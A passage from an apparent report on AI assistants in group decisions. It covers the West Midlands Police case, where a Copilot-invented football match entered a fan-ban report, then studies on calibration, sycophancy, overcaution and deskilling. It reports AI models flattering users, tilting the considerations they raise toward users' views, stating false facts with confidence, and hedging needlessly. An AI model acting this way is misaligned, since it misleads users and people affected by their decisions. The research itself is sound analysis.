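Psychological safety here means feeling free to disagree and that the group listens. The AI's own counterarguments did not increase it, but juniors felt less marginalised and more satisfied with them. One junior said they no longer felt like the only person who stood out. With the private channel, juniors felt less safe, more marginalised and less satisfied than with no AI. The seniors' ratings hardly changed.

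Interviews suggest why. Several seniors paid little attention to the AI's messages because they came from an AI. A junior who sent an argument through the AI could therefore see the group dismiss it and be unable to defend it without revealing that it was their own. When seniors ignored one of the AI's own counterarguments, the junior lost nothing. Juniors also had to decide what to tell the AI while following the discussion, then wait for its next turn, and by then the group might have moved on.

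The evidence is weak for Lee and colleagues' claim that the private channel increased participation. Juniors typed more characters but did not send more messages, and the increase in typing was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Only 12 juniors used each system, so the size of the harm is also uncertain.

The tasks had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether either system improved decisions. The groups followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. Some juniors were more satisfied with the AI's counterarguments even though the decision usually went against them. An employer who looked only at satisfaction could mistake it for real influence.

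The private channel would also be hard to use honestly at work, because it hides the junior's identity only while the seniors don't know the channel exists. Once they know, they may suspect that any objection from the AI came from the one junior in the room. They could then blame her for objections that the AI wrote itself.

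## A false chatbot answer in a police recommendation: West Midlands, 2025

In most of the experiments so far, a chatbot's wrong answer affected only the people who read it. In an organisation, someone can copy the answer into a document, and colleagues who read the document may never learn that the answer came from a chatbot. This happened at West Midlands Police, an English force, in 2025. An answer from Microsoft Copilot included a football match that never took place, and the force cited the match in a report on the risks of admitting an Israeli club's supporters to a stadium in Birmingham.

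The safety advisory group had confirmed the ban on those supporters eight days before it received the report, so the invented match did not cause the ban. But the police had made other false claims before the decision, and some may also have come from Copilot.

### From a search to a ban

Aston Villa were due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025 in the Europa League, a European club competition. Birmingham City Council convened its safety advisory group, in which the council, the police and others discuss an event's risks and advise on the conditions for holding it. The police had a "gold" commander in charge of strategy, a "silver" commander in charge of tactics, and "bronze" commanders in charge of particular tasks, such as intelligence.

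Three official documents establish most of the order of events. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) gives the preliminary findings of the police inspectorate, which Cooke then headed. Guildford (2026) is a letter to Parliament in which the force's chief constable at the time clarified his evidence. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) gives the conclusions of the MPs who scrutinise the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

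| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 September | An intelligence manager uses Copilot to find out when Maccabi last played in the UK, and the silver commander receives the result by email |
| 17 September | The intelligence manager includes the invented match in a briefing to the first gold meeting |
| 1 October | A chief inspector speaks to Dutch police commanders by video |
| 7 October | The silver commander briefs the advisory group, without material inaccuracies |
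| 9 October | The group's chair asks for a clearer rationale for excluding away supporters |
| 10 October | The gold commander replies with a letter that contains false claims about disorder in Amsterdam |
| 16 October | Officers brief the group again without repeating those claims, and the group confirms its advice to admit no away supporters |
| 24 October | The group meets to reconsider, with a written police report that includes the invented match |
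| 6 November | The match takes place without Maccabi supporters |

The police had real reasons for concern. They expected protests about the war in Gaza, and in early September they received intelligence that some local people had called on others to arm themselves. They still planned to host the away supporters. According to the Home Affairs Committee, the "tipping point" was the force's assessment of what happened when Maccabi played Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. Dutch official accounts broadly agree that some Maccabi supporters first caused disorder and that some local people responded with antisemitic violence.

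The force relied heavily on the video call of 1 October for its view of Amsterdam, but nobody recorded the call. The chief inspector took notes by hand, briefed the silver commander that day and the gold commander the next morning, then turned the notes into an email on 9 October and disposed of the originals. Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch commanders had said.

The advice of 16 October drew public criticism, including from the prime minister. The chair then asked the police for a written report, on which the group would base "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The silver commander's report, dated 23 October, contained much more material than the oral briefings, and more errors.

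### Eight errors, one traced to Copilot

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report and linked only the first to Copilot.

| Claim in the police report | What the inspectorate found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham on 9 November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | The Dutch commanders gave a figure of 1,200 |
| More than 200 travelling supporters had links to the Israeli military | The police had merged several sources and presented the result as fact |
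| 500 to 600 supporters targeted Muslim communities | Some supporters targeted individuals, but not residential communities |
| They tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police mentioned one flag, and official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentioned an assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw a Maccabi supporter into a canal |
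| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

The invented match had a precise date and a named competition. West Ham did play that day, but against Olympiacos of Greece, as Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told MPs in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). Such detail makes an answer look as though somebody has already checked it, yet anyone could have disproved this one with a list of past results.

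People can distort facts without help from AI. Guildford told MPs that the figure of 5,000 officers was a "professional assumption" about several days of policing. The Dutch commanders told Cooke that they had mentioned 5,000 officers, but in connection with a match in Paris. Mann thought that the figure of about 500 supporters came from adding a group of 50 to 70 involved in trouble in the city centre to 400 people in a casino, whom a hostile crowd was waiting to ambush. If he was right, the police counted the people in the casino as attackers when they were likely victims.

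All seven errors about Amsterdam made the disorder look worse or the supporters more dangerous. If the mistakes had been merely careless, some would probably have understated the disorder or the danger. Cooke's list is not a random sample, but it fits his finding of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes. He found no evidence that antisemitism played any part in the force's recommendation, and he attributed its unbalanced public statements to carelessness rather than deliberate distortion.

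The police also missed evidence that might have changed their minds. According to Mann, Maccabi had played 103 away matches in European competitions, including at Chelsea and Stoke. UEFA, which runs these competitions, had fined the club for crowd disturbance only once in 25 years, although there had also been several incidents involving flares. Mann considered flares and racist chanting real risks, but thought the police could manage them by bringing supporters to the stadium in escorted coaches.

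Cooke found that the force had apparently not spoken to police in other countries where Maccabi had played more recently. The force also failed to consult local Jewish representatives before recommending the ban. The Home Affairs Committee thought the force had therefore missed a chance to hear contrary views.

### How much did Copilot contribute?

The invented match probably did not affect the advice of 16 October. Copilot produced it when the police were still planning to host the away supporters, and Cooke's account of the two oral briefings gives no sign that the group heard about it. Mike O'Hara, who became gold commander on 17 October, told MPs that this timing showed nobody had searched for the match to justify a ban, and the dates support him on that narrow point.

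The invented match could, at most, have influenced the reconsideration on 24 October. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC, 2026) says the written report "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans". But the report came after the group had confirmed its advice, so it could only have supported keeping the ban.

Copilot's part in the false claims about Amsterdam is harder to assess. In January 2026, Cooke did not link any of them to AI. In February, the Home Affairs Committee reported confidential evidence that some of the key claims had come from a Copilot query. It also found that an AI search had supplied some of the questionable information in the 10 October letter, which the group's chair received before the decision. The letter mentioned people thrown into the river and disorder targeted at Muslim communities, but the committee did not specify which claims came from AI.

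Guildford had told MPs in December that very similar claims came from the Dutch commanders. Without a recording or the original notes, it is difficult to tell whether a particular claim came from the Dutch, from Copilot or from a misunderstanding. Keeping the notes would have made the claims much easier to trace.

Officers left the letter's false claims out of their briefing on 16 October, but Cooke points out that the gold and silver commanders would have had them in mind when they decided what to recommend. Copilot may therefore have reinforced a view that the police already held. The group might have made the same decision without Copilot, because it also considered the likelihood of protests and the wider risk to public safety.

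### Where a check could have caught the invented match

The first opportunity came before anyone used Copilot. A police football officer searched the national football intelligence system for Maccabi's previous visits and found nothing. Mark Roberts, who leads football policing nationally, explained in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that Maccabi had played in the country but the system held no record of any incidents. Police file reports there when something notable happens, so the empty result was some evidence that earlier visits had been peaceful.

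When the usual system showed nothing, the football officer turned to Google and the intelligence manager used Copilot. One MP asked why they had not simply stopped there. Using a chatbot was risky here because it can invent a plausible match when a database would correctly return none. The intelligence manager could have checked the answer against published results or asked either club.

The second opportunity to catch the error was the gold meeting of 17 September. A real match would have been a very useful precedent, because Maccabi supporters would have visited London less than two years earlier, during the same war. Asking London's Metropolitan Police how the supporters had behaved would have exposed the error. Guildford later told MPs he believed the force had not called because the information was irrelevant. But a peaceful visit would have been evidence against a ban, and apparently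 nobody considered what the match would imply if it were real.

The UK Football Policing Unit also reviewed the force's decision-making, and Guildford said the unit supported the decisions. Its review is dated 21 October, two days before the written report, so the unit could not have checked the final text.

Cooke found that some of the material in the written report had bypassed the force's own safeguard, its dedicated intelligence structure, and that the bronze commander for intelligence had no part in preparing it. He concluded that the force had not properly validated everything it relied on.

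Even so, the usual route might not have caught this error. According to Guildford, an intelligence manager had done the Copilot search and briefed the gold meeting on the result. Intelligence staff could have approved the report because they recognised the match as something they had already supplied. Someone had to look outside the police's own documents to catch the error.

The advisory group had the last opportunity to challenge the police before the reconsideration. Its chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". But the Home Affairs Committee concluded that the group had not challenged the police enough, even though the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record. The group had accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it needed to ask for more justification afterwards. People who have to justify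 a decision they have already made are likely to produce more arguments for it. The group could also have asked what evidence there was against the recommendation and where each important claim came from.

By then, the match had appeared in an email, a police plan, a briefing and a formal report. Each reader could assume that somebody earlier had checked it. A short note beside the claim, such as "Copilot, 5 September, not confirmed", would have corrected that assumption if people had copied the note along with the claim. Once somebody had checked the match, they could have added their source and the date to the note. The same practice would help with human guesses. If the report had labelled the 5,000 officers as the silver commander's estimate, readers would not have taken the figure for a fact from the Dutch police.

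### Four months to find the source

Mann exposed the false match in Parliament on 1 December. Guildford accepted that it was wrong and told MPs in the same session that it came from "social media scraping". When an MP suggested that the force had done an AI search, he replied, "No, not at all."

On 6 January 2026, Guildford told the Home Affairs Committee, "We do not use AI." He said an officer had found the match by searching Google. O'Hara also denied that the force had used AI. Guildford had given Cooke's inspectors the same assurance about the written report, but another interviewee told the inspectors clearly that the match came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination", meaning a false answer that an AI system presents as fact.

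Guildford wrote that he learned about the Copilot search on 9 January, four months after it took place and more than five weeks after MPs first asked about AI. He wrote to the Home Affairs Committee on 12 January to correct his evidence and apologise. The committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence on 6 January. However, others in the force knew by then, and the committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

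Asking whether AI was used may have made the truth harder to find. When Guildford mentioned Google, the committee's chair asked whether he meant its AI function. He could only say that, as he understood it, the officer had done a Google search. Search engines now show AI-written answers above ordinary links, so staff may not know whether they have used AI. It is more useful to ask for the page that confirms a fact, which nobody could have supplied for this match.

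### Political influence and official responses

The Home Affairs Committee also examined the politicians on the advisory group, which included councillors who had campaigned against the match. One had appeared in a video promoting a petition to cancel the match but did not declare an interest at the first meeting. She withdrew from the 24 October meeting. The committee could not conclude that political pressure had caused the decision, or confidently rule out political influence. It recommended barring elected politicians from such groups.

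The committee also criticised the government. Home Office officials learned on 8 October that a ban was likely, but ministers intervened only after the group had confirmed its advice, and did so publicly. The committee thought a private offer of extra resources before then might have led to a different outcome.

The Home Affairs Committee published the government's response on 29 April 2026. The government committed to exploring stronger guidance for safety advisory groups and criteria for designating football matches as nationally significant. Birmingham City Council agreed that the police had been the "key drivers" of the decision and commissioned an independent review of its own procedures.

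The inspectorate's wider report on how police forces contribute to these groups came out in September. It called for a government review of public safety arrangements at events, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026).

Guildford retired in January. The JC, a British Jewish newspaper, reported that his temporary successor, Scott Green, had accepted the finding of confirmation bias and suspended Copilot across the force until it had guidelines and better oversight. Green expected the force to use AI again. A pause is reasonable for an organisation that doesn't yet know how its staff have used a tool. But it would not have stopped the police from presenting an estimate as a fact or discarding the notes of an important call.

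The conduct investigation was still open on 26 August 2026. The IOPC said it had found an indication that a staff member, a senior officer and Guildford may have committed gross misconduct. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. The senior officer allegedly failed to ensure the written report was accurate, and Guildford allegedly failed to ensure it was sufficiently scrutinised. Two other senior officers are under investigation for potential misconduct. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

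### Why staff may not disclose that they used AI

The Home Affairs Committee saw evidence suggesting that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that Guildford and O'Hara did not initially know about it. That evidence does not explain why nobody told them sooner. The person who did the search may have seen it as routine and forgotten about it. They may also have feared the consequences, since disclosing unauthorised use would mean admitting to breaking a rule as well as making a mistake.

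Even when AI use is allowed, a supervisor may trust a report less after learning that AI helped to produce it. An employee who expects this reaction has a reason not to disclose their use of AI.

An invented example shows how strong that reason could be. Suppose a supervisor trusts 70% of reports when AI use is hidden, 30% when the employee discloses it, and none when the supervisor discovers it later. If the chance of discovery is 10%, an employee who says nothing will have 63% of her reports trusted on average (0.9 × 70%), compared with 30% if she discloses. Disclosure would lead to more trust only if the chance of discovery were above about 57%. Real employees may also care about honesty or fear losing their jobs, but a policy that relies on voluntary disclosure has to overcome the incentive to stay silent.

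Some loss of trust is justified. A supervisor who knows that a report contains unchecked chatbot answers should read it more carefully, and one who doesn't know may miss the errors. But if supervisors react the same way to everyone who admits using AI, an employee who checked every fact against a reliable source loses as much trust as one who checked nothing. She then has little reason to check, and even less reason to admit using AI.

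Recording the source of each important fact might reduce this penalty. If a report says only that AI helped, the supervisor can't tell which parts to doubt. A note that Copilot suggested a match and that the employee confirmed it on UEFA's website shows that she did her job. Mentioning Copilot also seems less like admitting a fault if everyone has to give sources, including for facts from colleagues and ordinary searches.

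When an employee marks a claim from Copilot as unconfirmed, managers would have to ask her to check the claim or remove it, which gives her a reason to write such a note again. If they punish her for using Copilot, the next employee may leave the note out.

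## How the assistant's behaviour affects trust: confidence, flattery and developers' rules

Copilot's invented football match looked reliable partly because it was so specific. People also judge an assistant's answers by how sure it sounds and whether it agrees with them. Developers can change these behaviours, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules about them.

### What stated confidence is worth

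An assistant's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the assistant is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80 in 100 should be right.

A team can use an assistant's stated confidence to decide which answers to check only if that confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This property is called discrimination, and an assistant can be perfectly calibrated without it. Suppose two assistants each answer 200 questions and get 160 right. One states 80% confidence every time. The other states 95% for half of its answers and 65% for the rest, and is right at exactly those rates. Both are perfectly calibrated, but 35 of the second assistant's 40 errors are among its less confident answers, so a team could find most of the errors by checking only those 100 answers.

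Language models have often been overconfident. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were.

### A trivia competition with AI teammates

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied how people use an AI's stated confidence when they want to win. 23 experienced quiz players, in nine teams, played 24 games across two tournaments. The 16 AI systems came from an open contest and used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Before each round, every team picked two systems as teammates, which it knew only by their nicknames.

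The first type of question tested delegation. Any player, human or AI, could interrupt the question to answer it. A right answer earned 10 points, while a wrong interruption lost 5 and barred the whole team from answering that question. People could mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game but had to decide before the next question began. After the start of a description of a man in a colourful top hat, one AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The right answer was Christ, and the AI's team immediately asked to mute it.

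The second type tested whether people accepted advice. The human players agreed on an answer, saw each AI's answer, confidence and explanation, and then gave a final answer.

| Answers to the second type of question | Right |
|---|---|
| Human players before seeing the AIs' answers | 42.6% |
| One of the team's two AIs, picked at random | 59.2% |
| The better of the two AIs' answers to each question | 77.5% |
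| Team's final answer | 81.4% |

The teams did better than they would have by always picking the right AI, which is a clear case of synergy. One reason is that the organisers had commissioned questions that would be hard for people and AI in different ways.

Teams rarely made mistakes about whom to believe. Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.7% of their opportunities to replace a wrong answer with the AI's right one. A wrong AI answer misled them in 1.5% of the cases where they had started with the right one. How the researchers calculated the first figure is unclear, because they also report that teams adopted 94.4% of correct AI answers, which would mean missing 5.6%.

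Teams did much worse than these averages when one AI repeated their wrong answer and the other had the right one. In those cases, they missed the second AI's help 60.7% of the time. They treated the first AI's agreement as confirmation, although that AI had only made the same mistake.

When people and AI disagreed, choosing an answer by the AI's stated confidence worked little better than chance, partly because different people had built the systems and their percentages were not comparable. For example, when asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI wrongly answered carbon with 93% confidence, while the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%.

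Even a single, well-calibrated AI tends to be right less often when the person disagrees with it, as in the invented screening example. A confidence score that doesn't account for the person's opinion will therefore be too high when they disagree, which is when they need it.

The players seldom relied on the percentages anyway. When they revised an answer, they mostly followed two AIs that agreed (55% of revisions) or their own knowledge (35%). They also read the explanations, but tended to choose those that contained quotations or repeated the question's wording, even though coherent reasoning was a better sign that the answer was right.

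Experience seems to have helped. When the two AIs disagreed, teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27% to 88% over the rounds. Muting also raised the scores of eight of the nine teams, although 73% of the decisions to mute came later than they should have. The rounds had different themes, so some of the improvement may be due to differences in the questions. The players also got quick feedback on their answers, which a hiring panel almost never gets.

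### Wording, explanations and sources

Assistants usually express confidence in words, and small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm fairly sure it's" 68% of the time and "I am certain it's" 96% of the time.

But a warning that lowers trust may not improve decisions if it doesn't help people tell which answers are wrong. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and a panel member normally accepts them all. If a general warning makes her reject 25 at random, she avoids 5 wrong answers but loses 20 right ones. If the assistant instead expresses doubt about 25 particular answers, 15 of them wrong, and she rejects those, she avoids 15 wrong answers and loses 10 right ones.

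The coloured lights in the second Pakistani trial were an attempt at that kind of warning. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three other warnings with 192 people. Participants answered eight hard medical questions with advice from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on half of them. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw the least certain words shaded in red. A fourth group saw no information about uncertainty.

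None of the displays made people more accurate. Shading the words raised agreement with right answers from 83% to 89%, but also appeared to raise agreement with wrong ones, from 52% to 57%. People who saw a score for each step became less confident in their own answers, yet they clicked on the links for checking less often (32% of the time, compared with 56% without scores). They may have felt that the steps had already been checked. Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that the model's uncertainty estimates were overconfident, so better estimates might have helped.

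*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) gives some support for that. When the researchers changed the wording of explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources separately. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with an AI's answers, half of which were right. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the middle two, and the final column assumes people would treat a more accurate AI's answers the same way.

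| What came with the AI's answer | Accepted it when right | Accepted it when wrong | Accuracy, AI right 50% of the time | Accuracy, AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

When people saw only the AI's answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers, so they mainly raised trust. Sources helped people tell the two apart, increasing acceptance of right answers and reducing acceptance of wrong ones. But if the AI were right 90% of the time, explanations would help more than sources, because there would be few errors to catch and many right answers to accept.

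Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one, but they also made people more confident in their final answers when the AI was wrong. The links in this experiment led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, which a team can't assume its own assistant's links will do. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations raised trust even when they did little to support the answer.

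Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the assistant claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People still accepted the answers with these explanations 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the other wrong answers with explanations. The contradictions arose by chance in particular questions, so the questions may explain some of the difference.

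### Does sycophancy strengthen people's views?

Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, could be a particular problem in a team whose members use assistants privately. If three panel members favour different candidates, each may return from a private chat with a stronger case for their favourite. If they all favour the same candidate, they may count three confirmations when the assistant has only repeated what each of them told it.

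In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found sycophancy in all kinds of personal advice. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. When the forum had judged that the poster did behave badly, the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time.

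In three experiments with 2,405 people, sycophantic advice made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either affirmed them or did not. Those whose AI affirmed them scored about one point higher on a seven-point scale measuring how right they thought they were, and about half a point lower on willingness to repair the relationship. In the other experiments, these effects did not differ significantly when the advice was warm rather than neutral in tone, or when people were told it came from a human.

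People also trusted the sycophantic AI more. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its models on users' ratings could therefore make them more sycophantic without intending to.

These experiments compared two kinds of AI advice and included no judgements made without AI. They show that a flattering assistant leaves people more convinced than a candid one, but not that a flattering assistant is worse than none.

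Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, made that comparison, and their result was more encouraging. They gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as investing money, forecasting a company's earnings and sharing a sum with a stranger. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. They then decided either without AI, after chatting with an ordinary assistant, or after chatting with one instructed to be more sycophantic. The assistants used GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o.

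The ordinary assistant was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet people moved away from their initial leaning after using it. The gap between those who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of its size without AI. People also made slightly smaller errors on questions with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom predicted that the assistant would push people further apart.

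This likely happened because 38% of the considerations still went against the user's leaning, and some of these were probably new to the user. With the more sycophantic assistant, the share supporting the user's leaning rose to 77% and the moderating effect almost disappeared. So sycophancy did influence people, but with the ordinary assistant the useful information had a larger effect.

People found the more sycophantic assistant less useful and less enjoyable, which seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues' findings. The difference may come from what each sycophantic assistant was compared with. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary assistant was already agreeable, whereas the other AI in Cheng and colleagues' experiments did not take the user's side in a personal dispute. People may like some agreement but not want an assistant that agrees even more.

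None of these experiments tested groups, so the idea that private assistants harden a team's disagreements is only an inference from individuals. The closest evidence is the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, where private assistants helped groups agree on the right candidate, but those assistants were told to challenge quick agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that ordinary private chats might even bring colleagues' views closer together, but their participants also became more certain of their final decisions. Panel members might return with more moderate views but be less willing to change them, and nobody has yet measured what happens when they meet.

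### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how each company wants its models to behave. Both discourage flattery and false confidence, but they differ in emphasis. The table summarises the constitution published in January 2026 and the Model Spec as of December 2025. Both companies revise these documents, so details may have changed.

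| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Avoid encouraging reliance that is not in the person's real interest | Avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant |
| Uncertainty | Convey neither more nor less confidence than the model has | Express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does |
| Disagreement | Be tactful, but don't give vague answers to avoid controversy | Don't change position just to agree with the user |
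| Users' reasoning | Encourage independent thinking and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions | Point out possible problems, then respect the user's decision |

Anthropic and OpenAI differ most clearly on dependence. Anthropic's test is whether the person would, on reflection, endorse relying on Claude. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can provide it. A panel member who wants to become a better interviewer might not endorse having Claude write every question. OpenAI's most direct rule on dependence is about emotional reliance, which has little to do with a hiring panel.

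OpenAI's standard for expressing uncertainty is more concrete than Anthropic's. The Model Spec ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right one, no answer above a wrong one, and a confident wrong answer last. An assistant following this ranking would have reason to hedge only when it might be wrong. Anthropic's rule is that an assistant's stated confidence should match its actual confidence, which is closer to calibration.

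The rules describe what the companies intend, but models don't always follow them. Conlon and Schwardmann gave GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o opening messages that described the same decision but leaned in opposite directions. On average, the models were 23 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when it supported the user's leaning. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rule that the factual content of an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases it.

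It does not prove a breach, because many of the decisions were matters of preference and the researchers had written their own instructions for the assistant. They also sent the messages to 54 other models from eight companies, including Anthropic. The average level of sycophancy was similar, and newer models showed no clear trend towards more of it. This comparison covered only sycophancy. For the rules on uncertainty, the evidence is mostly older and includes the studies that led Ibrahim and colleagues to conclude that models tend to sound confident and can't reliably express doubt.

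### When caution makes an assistant less useful

An assistant can also be too careful. If it hedges every answer or refuses to rank candidates because the panel should think for itself, it may be treating competent adults as if they could not judge advice. Anthropic's constitution criticises needless caveats and condescension about people's ability to make their own decisions.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) review the usual remedies for over-reliance in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* and conclude that each can backfire. For example, expressions of uncertainty are only as good as the model's calibration, and forcing people to think before they see an answer takes effort and can make them reject good advice. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, a caveat on every answer would probably lead a team to reject more right answers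 than wrong ones.

This is a good argument against general caution, but a weaker one against telling people when an answer is doubtful. A panel member who learns that the assistant is only 60% sure of a candidate's dates of employment can still use the answer, and she knows what to check. If the assistant withholds the answer, she can't decide for herself whether to use it. It is also hard to call a restriction paternalistic when a team chooses it for itself, for example by instructing a shared assistant not to recommend anyone until every member has recorded a view.

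Respecting the user's choice is also not enough when the assistant's mistakes could harm someone else. A panel member with 200 applications to review in one afternoon might, on reflection, be happy to rely on the assistant's shortlist, but an applicant it wrongly left out would not be, and she has no say in how cautious the assistant should be.

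## What happens to people's own judgement over time

Most experiments so far have lasted no more than a few hours, but a team may use an assistant for years. Over that time, three things could happen to its members' own judgement. For example, someone on a panel that screens applications might read them less carefully while the assistant is screening them. She might also gradually get worse at screening without it, which is called deskilling. A new colleague who has always had the assistant might never learn to screen at all.

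Relying on an AI assistant can make people less attentive, weaken skills they already have, or keep them from learning new ones. People often confuse these effects, but they have different remedies. Attention may return as soon as somebody switches the tool off, whereas a lost skill takes practice to recover and a skill never learned has to be taught. The effects also need different tests. Researchers can study attention by watching people use the tool. To study lost skills, they have to compare the same people's unaided work before and after a period of use. To study failure to learn, they have to train some people with the tool and others without it, then test everyone unaided.

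### Recruiters with better and worse AI

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, studied attention among 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so Dell'Acqua knew which decisions were right. The AI in the study was a prediction algorithm, not a chatbot.

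Some recruiters had no AI. The others had one that was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time, and the instructions stated its accuracy. Those with an AI assessed the first four applications alone, the next eight with the AI and feedback, and the last 32 with the AI but no feedback. Only the last 32 counted towards the results. The table combines Dell'Acqua's estimates of each AI's effect with the averages for recruiters who had no AI.

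| AI's own accuracy | Recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with a 75% accurate AI spent about 10 seconds longer on each application than those with an 85% accurate AI, who took about as long as recruiters without AI. Dell'Acqua takes the difference between the two AI groups as evidence that people with better AI "fall asleep at the wheel", but the better AI did not clearly make recruiters spend less time than they would have alone.

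Dell'Acqua's explanation resembles Cachon's argument that people rationally check less as AI improves. In a simple model, a recruiter checks everything if the AI is useless and can safely check nothing if it is perfect. Between these extremes, fewer cases seem worth checking as the AI becomes more accurate, so some of its remaining errors get through. The model assumes that recruiters who make the effort to check always find the right answer, but recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time. Dell'Acqua argues that the problem would remain if effort only improved accuracy, though recruiters would then lose less by skipping it.

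The evidence that better AI made decisions worse is weak. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", but the two groups' accuracy differed by only one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05 to 0.06) on a score that also accounted for recruiters' confidence.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the 85%-accurate AI would have done much better without the recruiters. They scored about 11 points below it, so they must have overruled its right answers more often than they corrected its wrong ones. Under-reliance therefore lowered their accuracy more than inattention did. Experience did not prevent this, as the nearly perfect AI raised accuracy by about 17 points among less experienced recruiters but by only 11 among experienced ones, who were more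 inclined to trust their own judgement.

Collins also notes that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. They described the 85% AI as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the 75% AI as performing "well" with "some mistakes". Either the figures or the wording could have made the recruiters more careful. The recruiters also never went back to working without the AI, so the experiment did not test whether they lost any skill.

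### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopies in late 2021. The tool marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, measured how often doctors working without the tool found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) or cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the tool was introduced to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

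This was an observational study, so something else that changed between the two periods, such as workload, could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity for more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Doctors in a hurry would have found fewer adenomas even if they had lost no skill. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study has no record of how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect how much they find.

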